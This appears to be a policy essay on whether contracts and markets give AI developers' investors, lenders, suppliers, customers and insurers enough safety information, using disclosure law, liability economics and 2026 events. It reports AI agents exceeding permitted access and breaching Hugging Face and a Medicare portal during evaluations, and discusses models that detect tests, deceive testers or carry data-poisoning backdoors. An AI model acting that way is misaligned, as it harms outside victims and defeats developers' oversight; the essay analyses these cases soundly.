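Senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. They also predicted what receivers would do, and on average they were right, so those who stayed silent generally had good reason to expect to benefit. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

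This is strong evidence against complete unraveling because revealing the number was free, the receivers knew that the sender had it, and nobody could lie. The earlier explanations for silence therefore don't apply. Similarly, if buyers in the example kept paying 50 to developers that stayed silent, the developers worth 0 and 25 would have no reason to disclose.

It's less clear how far the result applies to professional buyers of AI models. A bank's technology department has more money at stake than a participant in a laboratory experiment, and more experience of sellers who leave things out. But the finding about feedback is especially worrying for safety. A customer who uses a model every day soon learns how often it makes mistakes, but could go years without learning that a developer's silence concealed a rare, severe danger, and so might keep trusting developers who stay silent.

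### One evaluation, a thousand customers

Customers who distrust a developer's silence can investigate for themselves, but an investigation can cost more than it is worth to any one of them. Suppose an independent evaluation of a model costs $50,000 and is worth $30,000 to each of the model's 1,000 customers. No customer will commission it alone, because they would lose $20,000, even though the evaluation is worth $30 million to the customers as a group.

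Two customers could split the bill and each come out $5,000 ahead. But each customer would rather wait for others to pay and then read the results for free. This free-riding gets worse as the number of customers grows, because each can more easily assume that somebody else will act.

If the evaluation is worth more to each customer, say $60,000, the problem becomes duplication. Every customer then gains by commissioning its own, and together they could spend $50 million to learn what they could have learned from one. Some repetition is useful, though the thousandth evaluation would probably add little. A second evaluator may catch the first one's mistakes, and a bank and a games studio need to know somewhat different things.

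Markets can partly solve this problem. Akerlof observes that people who can identify good cars and guarantee their quality can profit from the gap between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept, and he sees this as the essential skill of a merchant. Credit reference agencies run a similar business. An AI evaluator could too, by testing a model once and selling the report to many customers. But one customer can pass the report to the next, so the evaluator may struggle to recover its costs. Akerlof also warns that institutions of this kind tend to concentrate power, which seems likely if only a handful of evaluators can test frontier models.

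The developer could pay for the $50,000 evaluation instead. That would add $50 to each bill if it split the cost among 1,000 customers, and it may already have most of the results. But the developer would then choose its own examiner and decide whether anyone sees the report.

A very large customer might commission an evaluation regardless of what other customers did, but it would have little reason to share the results, especially if its competitors used the same model.

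### The lawyers' version of the argument

Legal scholars had much the same argument about companies that sell shares. In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Easterbrook and Fischel thought these companies already had good reasons to disclose, since investors would pay less for the shares of a company that didn't. Companies could also make their statements believable, for example by hiring auditors. Easterbrook and Fischel worried little about amateur investors, because professionals trade on what they know, so the share price comes to reflect it, and amateurs pay the same price as everyone else.

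One argument for making disclosure compulsory is that what a company reveals helps investors value its competitors, but the company can't charge those investors for it. The company may also hesitate to publish information that its competitors could use. If the law binds every company, each discloses its own information but also receives its rivals'. The law can also require a common format, which makes companies easier to compare.

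Easterbrook and Fischel still doubted that the benefits of the American rules exceeded the costs. Compliance costs money, which large established companies can afford more easily than newcomers. Regulators, unlike companies, don't lose customers when they get disclosure wrong. Easterbrook and Fischel thought the evidence available at the time left the question open, and research on other industries has since added much more evidence.

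Coffee replied in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984) that investors and analysts do too little research of the kind that everyone can use, because whoever pays for it can't keep all the benefit. Compulsory disclosure subsidises analysts by giving them the raw material cheaply. It also reduces waste, since traders otherwise spend money digging up the same facts to get ahead of each other. Coffee was sceptical that companies would volunteer enough, because managers make the decision and their interests can differ from the shareholders'. Managers who plan to buy the company themselves, for instance, would want its share price to be low. He added that investors need information about companies even when share prices are accurate, to spread their risks sensibly.

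Several of these premises also apply to AI safety, but the protection that share prices give uninformed investors mostly does not. When a professional investor discovers a problem with a company and sells, the share price falls, so an amateur who buys later pays less. But if a bank discovers a flaw in an AI model and stops using it, a clinic still pays the same price for the flawed model. A listed developer's shares may fall on bad safety news, but this protects only people who buy the shares, and only against losses that reach the company.

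The premise that companies will volunteer information holds for faults that customers would notice and resent. It is much weaker for dangers to people who have no contract with the developer, because customers have little reason to pay less for a model that endangers someone else. Coffee's objection understates the difficulty here. He worried that managers would hide things from shareholders, but an AI developer's shareholders might be happy for managers to hide such a danger from everyone else.

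Easterbrook and Fischel's argument about competitors is stronger for AI safety than it was for shares. If one developer discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers, every developer using the method needs to know. But the discoverer has paid for the research and can't easily charge the others for it. Requiring all developers to disclose such findings would address this problem, although they might need to tell only each other and a regulator.

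A common format would also help, since customers can't compare two developers that ran different tests. But AI regulators are less likely than securities regulators to know what the format should require. Accountants have had a long time to agree on what a profit is, while a test of dangerous capabilities can become too easy within a year. Easterbrook and Fischel's doubts about regulators are therefore stronger objections here than in securities law.

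Coffee's subsidy would help AI evaluators, but less than it helps financial analysts. An analyst can do a great deal with published accounts, but an evaluator who reads a developer's test results still needs access to the model to check them. His point about wasteful trading hardly applies to customers, who test a model to find out whether they can rely on it and seldom to outsmart another buyer. His point about spreading risks matters most to insurers, because an insurer that covers 100 companies has not spread its risk well if they all use the same model and it has a serious fault.

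The cost of complying is a weak objection when the largest developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. A $1 million report would add 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million model. The expense would matter more to a small company, especially if the rules required it to run tests designed for its largest rivals.

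## What can investors, lenders, customers and insurers learn by asking?

A company's counterparties can use a contract to get information that no published report would contain. A bank about to lend a frontier developer $500 million, for example, can ask about the particular data centre that secures the loan and get an answer dated that week. It can promise secrecy, so the developer needn't worry that a rival or a hacker will read the reply. It can also write the answer into the loan agreement and demand its money back if the answer proves false, a remedy that readers of a public safety report don't have.

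That is the strongest argument for private inquiry, and it is largely right about ordinary commercial facts. It applies to safety only if counterparties ask about safety and the developer needs them enough to answer.

### Investors ask before they pay

Investors do most of their asking during due diligence, when their lawyers and accountants review the company's contracts, accounts and lawsuits. The investment agreement then contains warranties, which are statements of fact that the company promises are true. A warranty is useful even if nobody sues over it. If a developer has to warrant that nobody has stolen its model weights, and somebody has, its lawyers will insist on listing the theft as an exception, so the investor will learn about it.

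Lawyers often limit a warranty with the words "to the company's knowledge", which lets a developer sign it honestly without ever having tested for the danger it covers.

Large investors in a private company usually have information rights after they invest. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement for American start-ups gives major investors regular financial statements and lets them inspect the company's books. But it also lets the company withhold trade secrets, which could cover most of a developer's research, and the rights end when the company lists its shares.

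An investor's leverage comes from being able to withhold its money, which matters little when others are eager to invest. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was reportedly about six times oversubscribed, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its own target range. Shareholder votes add little leverage. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the strategic partners' shares mostly carry none, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

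In public, investors and analysts ask mostly about money. In June 2026 the data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on a scorecard with five parts: revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, the durability of its competitive advantage, and its independence from computing suppliers. Safety is not one of the five, though governance may cover some of it. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor in Anthropic said customers' growing alarm at their AI bills was a risk worth monitoring. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst wanted to know how much of Anthropic's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, but the interviewer also asked what models "going rogue" would mean for shareholders.

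Some investors surely ask more than this in private. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, had spent years funding work on existential risk, so he presumably asked about more than revenue. But investors do due diligence under confidentiality agreements, so if one finds something alarming and decides not to invest, the next generally can't find out why.

### What OpenAI's directors didn't know

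Company directors have much stronger rights than investors. A Delaware director can inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, question the chief executive, and vote to dismiss him. If formal rights are enough to get candid answers, directors should be able to get them.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and the directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in an interview the next year, as examples, that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

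OpenAI disputes the implication. An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. Only a summary of that review is public. The episode doesn't establish that Altman misled anyone about safety, but it shows that directors with a nearly unlimited right to ask could believe for years that they weren't getting candid answers.

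A right to inspect records helps only someone who knows which records to ask for. For example, a director who hasn't heard of a planned launch won't ask for its safety review.

The directors' remedy also failed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Even a large investor can be poorly informed: Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. After learning of the dismissal, Microsoft offered Altman a job.

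### Lenders took a guarantee instead

Lenders, unlike shareholders, can use covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave while it owes the money, such as sending quarterly accounts, giving notice of lawsuits or not borrowing more. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can often demand early repayment. A bank could add a covenant requiring the developer to report any theft of model weights within three days, or barring it from releasing a model before a named evaluator has tested it.

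The reported terms of Anthropic's recent borrowing contain nothing of this kind. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune, the equipment is sold if Anthropic stops paying, and Broadcom makes up the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt.

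Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. The guaranteed share is $29 billion, so Broadcom pays the $9 billion difference. The lenders lose $11 billion instead of the $20 billion they would lose without the guarantee.

The research group Epoch AI explains why suppliers give such guarantees. Lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation. They know much more about Broadcom and Google, which have longer histories and more varied income. With the guarantee, a lender can study Broadcom's finances instead of trying to predict much of Anthropic's future. This is a sensible way to deal with an information asymmetry, but it reduces the lender's need for the missing information without revealing anything new about Anthropic's models.

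The lenders still have to worry about the resale price of the chips. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that the specialised chips in the deal would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer companies can use them.

Another agreement shows that Anthropic's financiers can tie the price of financing to the company's behaviour. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to Broadcom to cover its lease payments. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost $1.68 billion a year. A rate that rose after a serious security failure would not be very new legally, since banks already make loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's carbon emissions.

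Some lenders may have asked about safety without the public learning of it, because full loan agreements run to hundreds of pages and newspapers report only the parts with large financial consequences. But a covenant that could halt a model's release would have such consequences, so newspapers would probably have reported it.

### Suppliers with $900 billion at stake

Anthropic's biggest contractual claimants are the companies that supply its computing power. By 10 November 2026 it had made $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The largest contracts whose terms have come out are these:

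| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Can it end early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | About $161.2 billion | Not reported | Largely no, for either side, except on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
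| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches it |

Most of these figures come from a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The SpaceX figure is from the version published in October, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

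A supplier with this much at stake seems ideally placed to inquire. It has the staff to understand a technical answer, and Anthropic admits that losing computing power would hurt Anthropic's business. Google and Amazon already learn much without asking. They handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 through their cloud marketplaces, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) notes that this lets them see its prices and commercial terms. A cloud company can presumably also see how much computing its customer uses and when, which could reveal a large training run.

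But the contracts that give suppliers power also limit how they can use it. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can leave the leases unless the other defaults, so Broadcom can't threaten to take back its chips because it dislikes an answer about safety. SpaceX is better placed, because either party could end the original agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal has since grown, and Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with the same notice.

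The suppliers' incentives are a bigger problem than their contracts. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month from July to September 2026. If Anthropic stopped selling a model for two months to investigate a danger, it would still owe nearly $12 billion for those months. A supplier that wants to be paid on time therefore has more reason to ask whether a model will sell than to welcome a long delay for testing.

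Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. SpaceX develops the Grok models, and Google develops Gemini. Anthropic would be foolish to show either of them how its safeguards work or what its unreleased models can do, even under a confidentiality agreement. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, argues that neither compute suppliers nor customers are currently set up to restrain a developer. Judging by the terms made public so far, that seems right about the suppliers.

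### A tenth of revenue, or $100,000 a year

Customers vary far more than suppliers do. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five unnamed customers made up about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to The New Republic, two accounted for about a fifth, and many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. At the other end of the scale, nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

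A customer that supplied a tenth of Anthropic's revenue brought in about $3.3 billion over those nine months, and it can negotiate its own contract. It might ask for early access to a new model, prompt notice of incidents, a right to audit, or a meeting with the engineers who ran the safety tests. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time, so refusing such requests could be expensive for Anthropic. The largest customers plausibly get much more information than Anthropic publishes, but their contracts aren't public, and the two firms suspected to be among them both have AI products of their own.

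A government buyer may spend less than Microsoft, but it can make inspection a condition of bidding, and its staff may have clearance to read secret material about weapons. American federal agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a programme in which assessors test the provider's security controls before the service goes into use. One agency can rely on another's approval, which is unusual when private buyers make inquiries. But FedRAMP tests protection of the government's data, so a model could pass even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

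A firm that spends $100,000 a year with Anthropic provides about one 350,000th of Anthropic's revenue and accepts its standard terms. The 2024 version of those terms puts the duty to answer reasonable requests for information on the customer, so that Anthropic can check that the customer is obeying the usage policy. A summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes a clause under which Anthropic accepts no liability for incorrect advice or for errors in automated actions. Software companies use such clauses all the time, so the customer can't infer much from this one, even though by Grossman's reasoning buyers should treat a refusal to cover losses as a bad sign.

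Many firms buy Claude through Amazon or Google and will put their questions to the reseller. But a European firm that builds Claude into its own product has a legal right to some documentation.

Customers usually inquire by sending suppliers a long security questionnaire, with questions about matters such as how they encrypt data, who can see it and how quickly they report a breach. Answering thousands of these is tedious, so suppliers also offer an independent attestation. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over areas including security, availability and privacy. The customer usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it.

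An outside audit is the most efficient form of private inquiry because one examination serves thousands of customers, and the auditor has seen the evidence. But the company chooses which systems the audit report covers. A report on the service that handles customers' data may not cover the research computers where the next model is being trained. For ISO 42001, a newer certificate for managing AI, auditors check that a company has a process for assessing the risks of its AI systems. They don't judge whether a given model is safe.

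Customers' publicly reported worries are mostly about ordinary business matters, such as cost, rather than severe risks. Axios describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% had cut their costs by less than 10% with AI. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the consultancy Forrester, names costs and trust as what matters to business buyers, and "trust" could include severe risks. Companies seldom publish the questionnaires they send, so there is little public evidence about how often these include questions about dangerous capabilities.

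### What a customer's own tests miss

A customer who distrusts the paperwork can test the model. This often works very well for the customer's own purposes. A law firm, for example, is well placed to judge whether a model drafts leases properly. A customer also has an advantage over the developer because it can check a random sample of the model's real work from last week. Models can increasingly detect artificial tests and may behave differently in them, but this is unlikely to affect a sample of ordinary work.

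Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose the law firm runs 1,000 tests and the model passes all of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 passes is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If it then sends the model 50,000 requests a month, about 150 of them could still fail.

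As a rule of thumb, *n* clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. The firm would need about 30 million clean tests to rule out a failure that happens once in ten million requests. The result holds only if future requests resemble the tested ones, and an attacker's requests won't.

Knowing how the developer trained the model would help the firm decide what to test. Suppose somebody tampered with a coding model's training data so that it writes safe code except when a file mentions a certain company. A customer could test the model for a year without ever typing that company's name. The training records might reveal the tampering quickly, but the customer has no access to them and can't recreate them by testing the finished model.

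Nor can a customer's tests show how well the developer protects the weights, or what its unreleased models can do.

Rare misbehaviour by AI agents is particularly hard to test for. A firm might want to know whether an agent would break into another computer if that helped it finish a task, but ordinary office work offers few chances to find out. The firm could build a fake computer for the agent to attack, but that would again be an artificial test, which the agent may recognise.

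Customers may usually share what they find in their own tests, though the bug that a bank finds may reveal something about the bank.

### Insurers could ask for everyone

Insurers may help overcome the weak position of small customers. An insurer that covered all 1,000 customers in the earlier example would buy the $50,000 evaluation that none of them would buy alone. LawAI, a legal research group, makes a similar point about fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours become safer too, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it.

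An insurer can also often refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder lied about something important when applying. And because it has to assess the risk to set a price, it has to consider the answers it gets.

Whether this reduces harm in practice depends on the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers succeeded or failed at making an activity safer, and uses them to build a framework that it applies to frontier AI as a test case. One factor is whether the insured company is "judgment-proof", meaning it could never pay for all the damage it might do. Such a company has too little reason to take care or to buy enough insurance.

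So far many insurers have responded to AI by preparing not to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* sets them out:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI.
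- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. A filing permits an insurer to use the wording, but the insurer may not have done so. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

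An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to find out how likely they are, because it won't have to pay for them. Broadcom's guarantee similarly removes a bank's reason to ask about risk. Insurers are the best placed to ask on behalf of thousands of small firms, but they will lose their incentive to do so if exclusions become normal.

Insurers' caution is reasonable. The Geneva Association, the industry's research body, lists information asymmetry and the size of possible losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. According to aicentral, an executive at the insurance broker Aon estimated that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worried that a fault in a widely used model would produce thousands of claims on the same day. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate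 across different kinds of policy.

When insurers ask about AI, they generally ask the businesses that use it rather than the developers. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists new underwriting questions among the changes that businesses face at renewal. A firm can tell its insurer which AI tools it uses and whether a person checks their output, but even an honest firm can't describe how the developer trained the model it rents or how well the developer protects the weights.

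### Specialist cover and its audits

A few specialists do examine AI systems before insuring them. Armilla offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses a model before covering it and pays if the model's performance later falls below the level it measured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, bases its insurance on audits of AI agents against its own standard. The standard covers data protection, reliability, and safeguards against cyberattacks and other catastrophic misuse. This is one of the few documented cases of an insurer asking about severe risks.

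The audits test a particular product, such as a customer-service agent, to check that its safeguards block dangerous requests. They don't test the developer's unreleased models. Specialist policies also don't always cover the AI that businesses worry about. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the policyholder can't explain. Since researchers often can't explain a frontier model's answers, a literal reading of that exclusion could rule out nearly all frontier models.

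Developers have had trouble buying enough cover. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million for emerging AI risks by late 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, and was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

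Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that for a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage more fully. Expertise matters here as much as capacity, because an insurer that doesn't understand a danger will not know what to ask about it.

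Insurers have had power over companies when the law made cover compulsory. In 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts. Almost no major oil port lets a tanker dock without that insurance. An AI developer can release a model without insurance, so an insurer that gets an unsatisfactory answer can refuse to cover the developer but can't keep the model off the market.

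### Why a careful lender might not ask

Even a counterparty with plenty of bargaining power and expertise might reasonably skip the questions that matter most to the public. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt it. A bank that has lent it $5 billion would lose at most that, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. The expected damage to everyone is $100 billion a year, or 2,000 times as much.

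The bank can cover its own share of the risk by charging one more percentage point of interest. It would pay perhaps a few million dollars to learn whether the true chance was 1% or 2%, because the answer would change the interest rate it should charge. It has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on reducing the chance to zero, although society would gain $100 billion in a single year if it did.

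In the worst case, the incentive disappears. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%, according to the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter's author jokes that the shares and the bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. A rational bondholder would indeed ignore extinction when choosing which security to buy.

No reported contract term makes credit, computing power or payment depend on the result of a dangerous-capability test. There is also no public record of a lender or customer declining or ending a deal with a frontier developer because of such a result, though a party that did so would probably have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

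The counterparties' interests are closest to the public's when a danger would ruin the developer before it hurt many other people. Theft of the model's weights could destroy the value of the developer's main asset. An agent that breaks into a customer's network could lead to lawsuits or a government order to withdraw the model. Any competent lender ought to ask about both. But the same lender is unlikely to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, unless it thinks the developer would have to pay for the harm.

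## What about people who have no contract with the developer?

Lenders and investors have a financial reason to ask only about their own losses, so even honest answers may do little for people who have no contract with the developer. Their questions cover most of what victims would want asked if the developer can pay for an accident in full. But when the damage would exceed what the developer can pay, no lender or investor has a financial reason to ask about most of the danger.

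### Creditors who never chose to lend

A bank that lends to a company is a voluntary creditor because it agreed to rely on the company's ability to pay. A cyclist hit by the company's van never agreed to that, so he is an involuntary creditor once a court awards him damages. His claim is in tort, the branch of law that lets people sue over wrongs such as careless injury even if they have no contract.

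Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), defend limited liability for debts to voluntary creditors but oppose it for debts to involuntary ones. A lender can look at a company's assets and charge more or refuse to lend. A cyclist hit by one of the company's cars had no chance to check its balance sheet before the collision, let alone demand payment for the risk. The owners alone therefore decide how much of their property the cyclist's claim can reach. Hansmann and Kraakman cite taxi companies that held few assets and carried only the minimum insurance the law required, which was typically a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident.

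Many small customers are in much the same position as people with no contract, because having a contract doesn't always make someone a voluntary creditor. Hansmann and Kraakman ask whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal. A bank lending $500 million could have done so, but a clinic that accepts a developer's standard terms, and knows nothing about how the developer trained the model, arguably could not. *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims* (Cheng, 2014) goes further and rejects the usual argument that contract creditors had their chance to negotiate.

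### A tenth of the danger

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how people and companies behave when they couldn't pay for all the damage they might do. Shavell points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000.

Suppose that a developer has $100 billion of assets and runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The developer's expected payment is the probability multiplied by the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller:

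0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

Shareholders and creditors together can lose at most $100 billion, so they have reason to ask about only a tenth of the expected harm. The other $900 million a year falls on people who have no contract with the developer.

Suppose a safeguard costing $300 million a year removed the risk completely. Society would gain $700 million a year, but the developer would lose $200 million a year if it paid for the safeguard.

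Investors also have no reason to care how bad an accident would be once it is bad enough to ruin the company. An emergency shutdown system that limited the damage to $200 billion would reduce expected harm by $800 million a year but save the developer nothing, because a $200 billion accident would still bankrupt it. Investors might therefore ask how likely a disaster is, but not whether it would kill a thousand people or a million.

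Even a tenth is an optimistic estimate of what victims would recover. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that under American bankruptcy rules, secured creditors (lenders with a claim on particular property) are paid before tort victims. If $60 billion of the developer's assets secure its loans, the victims can reach only $40 billion, or 4% of their losses. They can't claim leased chips, because the developer doesn't own them. A high share price doesn't help much either, since a catastrophe would probably wipe out most of the shares' value.

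In theory, a developer's investors should worry about the whole loss from any accident that costs less than $100 billion, because the developer can pay for it. The known breaches of 2026 were all far below that size, but the victims couldn't sue or complain until they knew who had harmed them, and one victim didn't know that anything had happened.

### Who found out, and when

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents have fairly complete public timelines. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates of the Hugging Face incident from a presentation by OpenAI. The dates for the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance, come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails tabled in parliament.

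| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Mid-July 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| OpenAI learns its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September; staff read the email on 11 September |
| The public learns of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| The public learns OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

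Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't yet know whose. The same day, according to Willison, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. If Hugging Face had then asked whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, it could have received an honest but wrong answer.

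OpenAI could have known earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this took "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But the government was responsible for two of the weeks that passed before SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).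 The warning took nine days to reach Albanese's office.

In OpenAI's defence, it found the breach by searching back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then voluntarily disclosed it. Without that search, Services Australia might never have known about the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

OpenAI wasn't the only developer with such incidents. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore heard about the earliest breach at least three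 months after it happened.

### What could the victims have asked?

A careful security team could have learned beforehand that this kind of attack was possible. Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and public cyber benchmarks had already suggested this. One such benchmark, ExploitGym, came out in May, and anyone could read its results without asking a developer. Willison notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that the best model on it turned 157 of 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

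But outsiders couldn't know that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, or that its agents had already exceeded their permitted access. To find out, Hugging Face would have had to ask something like "Have any of your unreleased agents reached the internet without permission this month?" It had no particular reason to think of that question, and OpenAI had no obligation to answer.

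Services Australia was in a worse position. It would have had to ask every frontier developer repeatedly, because an answer given in April would not have covered June. Every hospital, bank and government office with a website would have had to do the same. A public notice would spare them from having to ask, although one published after the breach would have helped only later victims.

Outsiders didn't choose the questions after the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the attack, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of May and June fell outside that week, and the public knows about them because OpenAI described them in its report.

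### Could the law make somebody else ask?

The best reply is that strangers don't need information if somebody with money at stake will use it on their behalf. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, and compulsory insurance ensures that it can pay. Together they could give an insurer a reason to ask about dangers to the public, and an insurer is more likely than an ordinary person to understand the answer.

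In the worked example, the law could require the developer to insure against the full $1 trillion. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year, so the developer would pay for all of the expected harm. It could save $500 million a year by convincing the insurer that it had halved the risk. The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily because, by Shavell's reasoning, nine tenths of the premium would cover losses that it wouldn't otherwise bear.

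Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind can change an industry. In the 1970s, many American hazardous-waste companies were small and had very little capital, so they had little to lose if anyone sued. A 1976 law required minimum assets or insurance. A 1980 law extended liability to the owners and operators of waste sites, and courts sometimes read it to include lenders and customers. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the industry came to have fewer, larger companies with much more of their own money at risk. This is encouraging because the companies could pay for more of their accidents, but it doesn't show that they had fewer accidents.

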